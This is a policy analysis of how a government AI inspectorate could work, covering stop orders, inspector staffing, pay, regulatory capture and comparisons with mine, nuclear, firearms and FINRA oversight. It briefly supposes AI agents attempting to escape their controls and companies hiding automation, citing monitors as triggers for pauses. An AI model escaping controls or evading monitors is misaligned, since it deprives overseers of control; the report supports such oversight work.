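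Who can order a model stopped should depend on how many people the order would affect. MSHA can trust a single inspector to clear a tunnel because a mistake would only interrupt production at one mine. A mistaken recall of a popular model could disrupt hospitals and businesses around the world, so only a senior official should be able to order one. An inspector inside an AI company could have the narrower power to pause a training run or a group of internal agents for a day while senior officials decide what to do. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack gave more than 30 hours' warning, which is enough time for an inspector to act but probably not for a court to hold a hearing.

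Even a short pause in training can be expensive. If chips rent for $2 an hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, or $14.4 million over ARI's 72 hours. An inspector should therefore need evidence to order a pause, such as a failed monitor, a test result above a published threshold or an agent's attempt to escape its controls, and not just a general worry about how capable the next model might be. If Congress wants to stop training because of that worry, it should set a limit that applies to every developer.

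Before a model is released, the government can wait for a dispute over a test to be settled, because few people depend on the model yet. Withdrawing it after release causes more disruption and may not remove the danger, especially if the developer has published the weights. The law should therefore require the main safety tests before release and reserve recalls for serious new evidence. The European Commission can already require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

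Every stop order should describe the danger, cover no more than necessary and list the conditions for lifting the order. If any evidence is secret, a judge can read it in private. The first appeal should go to someone outside the inspectorate, as it does for mines. A simple way to correct obvious mistakes would also help. A company in the position of the Cheyenne gun shop could then show the missing document and reopen the same day.

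## Staffing, expertise and independence of inspectors

An inspector who can pause a training run must understand it well enough to know when to pause it, and must be willing to anger the company. These requirements are in tension because the people who know an industry best have usually worked in it and may want to work in it again.

### Recruitment and training

MSHA hires miners as inspectors, since the Mine Act requires it to choose, as far as feasible, people with at least five years of practical mining experience. It then trains them for about 18 months to two years. The NRC mostly hires engineers. Early-career recruits can join an 18-month program covering several parts of the agency, according to NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. Future resident inspectors must also complete NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification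 Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025), which includes a check that they are ready to work at a plant and a practical examination before a board. ATF requires no experience in the gun trade, and its basic course for investigators takes about ten weeks.

These differences make sense because matching serial numbers to a book is easier than judging whether a pump would start in an emergency. But an agency can train people well and still put them in the wrong job. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes an engineer who joined the NRC after 30 years with pressurized water reactors and ended up working on boiling water reactors, the other main American type. In a survey the article cites, 19 percent of respondents thought the NRC didn't properly consider expertise when it assigned resident inspectors to sites. An AI inspectorate would make the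 same mistake if it sent an expert on biological weapons to check how a company monitors its AI agents.

### Headcounts and funding

ATF lost almost a sixth of its industry operations investigators in one year, even though its budget stayed at about $1.6 billion. ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) lists 857 investigators, and the next edition lists 722. The average investigator completed slightly more firearms compliance inspections, up from 11.3 to 11.7, so ATF seems to have inspected fewer dealers because it had fewer investigators. Investigators also inspected 8,562 applicants for firearms licenses in fiscal 2025, slightly more than the number of existing licensees they inspected.

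The NRC is losing people faster than it can replace them. It expects to employ the equivalent of about 2,282 full-time staff in fiscal 2026, but in the first half of that year it hired 17 people and lost 289. Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reports that Commissioner Crowell told senators in May that 510 employees had left in 16 months and 59 had joined. The White House's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would cut another 196 posts, according to FedScoop.

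MSHA had funding for 1,635 posts in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the agency has requested 1,590 for 2027, with 46 fewer in enforcement, but still plans to carry out every inspection the law requires. The agency hopes technology will help and is testing a helmet that uses AI to point out hazards and record the inspection. The firm doubts that a camera would find much that a trained inspector would miss.

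Most of these inspectors are on or near the ordinary federal pay scale, which is capped at just under $200,000 a year. Taxpayers fund ATF and MSHA. The NRC gets about 93 percent of its budget, $928 million of $999 million, from fees on the companies it regulates. Fees haven't protected its staff, though, because Congress still sets the budget and the NRC was subject to a hiring freeze in 2025 like other agencies.

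The table compares staff with sites. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because MSHA's includes all agency staff, while the NRC's includes only resident inspectors, at the minimum of two per site. The last column uses ARI's plan, assuming six frontier developers.

| | NRC residents | MSHA | ATF investigators | ARI's examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | At least 108 | 1,635 | 722 | 60–72 |
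| **Sites** | 54 plants | 12,568 mines | 136,694 licenses and permits | 6 developers |
| **Ratio** | 2 people per plant | 8 mines per post | 189 licenses and permits per investigator | 10–12 people per developer |

Without gun collectors, whom ATF rarely has reason to visit, each investigator would still have about 120 licenses and permits to cover.

### How regulators drift toward the companies they regulate

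A regulator is captured when it puts the interests of the companies it regulates ahead of the public's. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay comparing AI with banking and nuclear power, describes two ways this can happen. In material capture, inspectors are lenient with a company because they hope for a well-paid job there. In cultural capture, they adopt the company's point of view after years of daily contact with staff they admire. The risk grows with inspectors' discretion, and confidentiality makes capture harder for outsiders to notice.

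An inspector can also become too hostile. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism" toward a plant. Managers must watch each inspector at work at least once a year, if practicable, and record the inspector's objectivity in the annual appraisal. Resident inspectors must spend at least a week each year inspecting another site.

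The NRC limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant. The limit was seven years from 1997 until September 2025, when the commissioners raised it to ten. The NRC cited "continued difficulty" in filling the posts. One commissioner pointed out that having to move at least every seven years put people off the job.

Rotation also deprives the agency of knowledge. A resident who has spent years at a plant knows which valves tend to leak and which managers give evasive answers. To preserve some of this knowledge, the NRC normally has the old and new residents overlap for about three months. NRC's *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2025) refers to a minimum stay of four years. But the residents can't overlap if the old one leaves before the agency finds a replacement. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar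 Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that seven resident offices fell below 90 percent staffing in 2025, down from nine in 2024.

Federal ethics rules cover inspectors' finances and later employment. NRC inspectors can't own shares in reactor owners. Former inspectors can never represent a company before the government in a specific matter they handled as officials, but they can usually work for that company.

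### Whether the safeguards work

Most of the evidence concerns whether the NRC follows its own rules, not whether its inspectors are biased. The agency gave itself its worst rating, red, for resident inspectors' experience at other sites in 2025. Aird blames that year's government shutdown and expects the rating to recover. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General (OIG), which investigates the agency from within, found that the rules themselves conflicted, with one manual setting a flat seven-year limit on residents' stays and another allowing exceptions. NRC OIG (2025) concluded that such contradictions could create the appearance of a conflict of interest. The office also investigated a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed inspectors' findings, but did not substantiate it.

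Outside specialists provide another safeguard because they haven't spent years with the plant's managers. The NRC cut their visits in March 2026. The commissioners also told staff in their memorandum to train residents to take over some of the specialists' inspections. With residents also staying longer, fewer new inspectors will come to each plant. The White House has proposed cutting the inspector general's funding by 24 percent. Each change might be defensible alone, but together they weaken several protections against capture.

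Inspectors general can find failures that an agency overlooks or hides, as the Labor Department's did with the missed mine inspections. DOL OIG's *Despite Past Success, MSHA's Mine Emergency Response Preparedness Hampered by Persistent Issues* (2026) describes another failure, in which MSHA spent an estimated $9.5 million on buildings for a move that never fully happened, although its leaders had said they lacked the money for required inspections in the Pacific territories. The auditors couldn't make MSHA act on their advice, however, and by August 2025 it still hadn't carried out six of the nine recommendations they had made in 2017.

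### How many AI inspectors a government would need

ARI's fictional company, Unicorn AI, has a permanent team of 10 to 12 government examiners, led by an examiner-in-charge. The examiners read test results and internal records and meet the safety staff regularly, but they don't run the company or approve its research. At that staffing level, six developers would need 60 to 72 examiners. Unicorn is the twelfth company in ARI's story, and twelve companies would need 120 to 144.

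Besides the examiners, ARI would have separate specialists test every developer's models, with one group for each of its five risk areas. Eight people per group would add 40. Data centers would need inspectors as well. Suppose there were 100 large ones, each inspected twice a year, and each inspection took 500 hours, including about 300 to check a random sample of chips. At 1,800 working hours per person per year, that would take 56 people. With the examiners, the total would be roughly 160, not counting managers, lawyers and support staff.

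Those extra staff could easily outnumber the inspectors. MSHA's average inspection times add up to about 444,000 hours a year, which is full-time work for about 250 people. Most of the agency's 1,635 posts are taken up by travel, reports, laboratories, training and management.

The federal government has little to build on for AI inspections. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, isn't an inspectorate with permanent teams inside companies. The largest comparable teams are private. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo Research is sending six to OpenAI. Each team is about half the size ARI envisions.

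Still, 72 people is a small number for a government; the NRC lost four times as many in six months. The difficulty is finding people who understand frontier models and would accept a federal salary. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, at least five times the top of the ordinary federal pay scale.

Paying all 72 examiners that much would cost $72 million a year, or $12 million per developer. For a company that spends $10 billion over three years, the FRONTIER Act's upper threshold, that is under 0.4 percent of annual spending. The actual cost would be lower because only some examiners would need to be AI researchers. Others could come from computer security, accounting or nuclear inspection, where people already know how to question a manager and follow up an incomplete answer.

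*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* (Wills) suggests that government can also attract people by offering public service and real authority over decisions. Some researchers do give up company jobs for this kind of work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) mentions an Anthropic employee who recently left for METR.

Recruits from AI companies would own shares in their former employer, which miners who become inspectors seldom do. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so these recruits would have to sell their shares before inspecting that company.

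### Government, private or industry-funded inspectors

There are three main proposals for who should employ the inspectors.

| | Government examiners | Private embedded evaluators | Industry-funded regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the inspector** | The agency | Usually the developer | The regulator |
| **Who pays** | Taxpayers, or companies through compulsory fees | Donors or developers | Companies, through a compulsory charge on computing |
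| **Salaries** | Federal scale, unless Congress makes an exception | Up to the evaluator | About $1 million for top engineers |
| **Main weakness** | Hard to recruit experts | Developer can end the arrangement | Industry helps to run it |

Private evaluators already have some of the necessary expertise and can start work without a new law. But a company that chooses its own inspector can replace a strict one. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to private auditing and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. Insurers would have their own money at stake, which would give them a reason to judge a developer's risk of ordinary losses carefully, but a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer could pay.

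The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published on September 18, 2026, with more than 100 signatories, tries to make private evaluation more independent. Besides access like that of highly privileged employees, AI Evaluator Forum sets four conditions:

- **Independence:** developers must not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.
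- **Different viewpoints:** each developer should host several evaluators with different expertise, who can say publicly where they disagree.
- **Transparency:** evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings, with only limited and temporary redactions.
- **Protection from retaliation:** an evaluator should be safe from retaliatory lawsuits, and its funding should survive an unflattering report.

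The last condition is the hardest to meet, because even if a contract promises the same fee whatever the evaluator finds, the evaluator knows that the company decides whether to invite it back. Compulsory fees avoid this problem, since a reactor owner must pay the NRC however many violations its inspectors find. Several signatories work for evaluation groups and have an interest in the arrangement they recommend, although the conditions would also restrict those groups.

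Evaluators' personal ties are also disputed. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics object to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI risk. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended, and has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers.

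None of this shows that the investigation was biased, and METR's report included much that was embarrassing for OpenAI. But a federal official whose spouse sat on a company's board would normally have to stay out of decisions about that company, and private evaluators should follow the same rule. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that their research community has always been small. That is true, but a small community is a reason to require disclosure of such ties and to put someone without them on every team.

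Thomas proposes an industry-funded regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Every frontier developer would have to join. The regulator would write rules, inspect its members and penalize them. A federal agency built from part of CAISI could reject the regulator's rules and step in if the regulator failed to act. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for something similar.

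Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three, and new members would need majority support from each group. Thomas argues that such a board would also be more stable than an independent agency, whose head the president can now dismiss at will. That advantage is real, since a new administration quickly reversed ATF's policy on revoking licenses.

FINRA's record is less encouraging. The Tech Trenches blog post *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* describes law professor Andrew Tuch's study of every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013. Tuch found only 18 cases in which FINRA punished investment bankers, none for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. The low number doesn't measure how much misconduct FINRA missed, but Tuch called self-regulation of investment bankers a failure. Thomas's plan also lets companies lend employees to the committees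 that draft the rules, which makes cultural capture more likely.

Thomas's main argument for a private body is that Congress would never let civil servants earn $1 million. But Congress has gone part of the way. Since 1989, it has let several federal financial regulators set salaries outside the ordinary scale. One of the main bank regulators is also funded by fees from banks. A government inspectorate with similar freedom, funded by developers, would have most of the advantages of the private body Thomas proposes without giving the industry seats on its board. Private evaluators could then provide a second opinion.

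### Keeping AI inspectors independent

In a longer paper quoted in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, Wills lists eight measures against capture:

- move supervisors to a different institution at least every five years;
- do more of the traditional on-site work elsewhere;
- make supervisors wait several years before joining a company they supervised;
- examine the same issue at several companies at once;
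- divide responsibility among agencies with overlapping powers;
- have other organizations review the supervisors' work;
- hire people with different intellectual backgrounds;
- appoint someone to argue against the team's conclusions.

Rotation should be easier in AI than at reactors. Most frontier developers have large offices in the San Francisco Bay Area, so an examiner could change companies without moving, which removes the NRC's main difficulty. Some knowledge would still be lost. In ARI's story, the examiner-in-charge notices that a safety test now takes two weeks instead of six, which a new arrival might miss. Replacing a few members of each team every year, instead of all of them every five, would keep some of that knowledge.

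Making examiners wait several years before they can join a developer would discourage applicants. An engineer who could earn $1 million a year at a developer might give up $2 million or more by agreeing to wait two years. The inspectorate could pay former examiners part of that salary while they wait, or let them work in universities and nonprofits. Having no waiting period would save money, but every examiner would then be inspecting a possible future employer.

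Moving work off site would reduce the social contact that leads to cultural capture, but it would also remove the main benefit of having examiners there. Comparing several companies protects against capture better. Specialists who test every company's models for hacking ability can tell when one company's safeguards are weaker, even if the examiners stationed there have come to regard them as normal.

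Under ARI's plan, the developer also reports each quarter how much of its AI research it has automated, and the examiners make their own estimate. A large difference could mean that the company is hiding something or that the examiners don't understand its work. Close agreement would be reassuring only if the examiners had gathered their own evidence, so an outside auditor should occasionally repeat the estimate from the original records.
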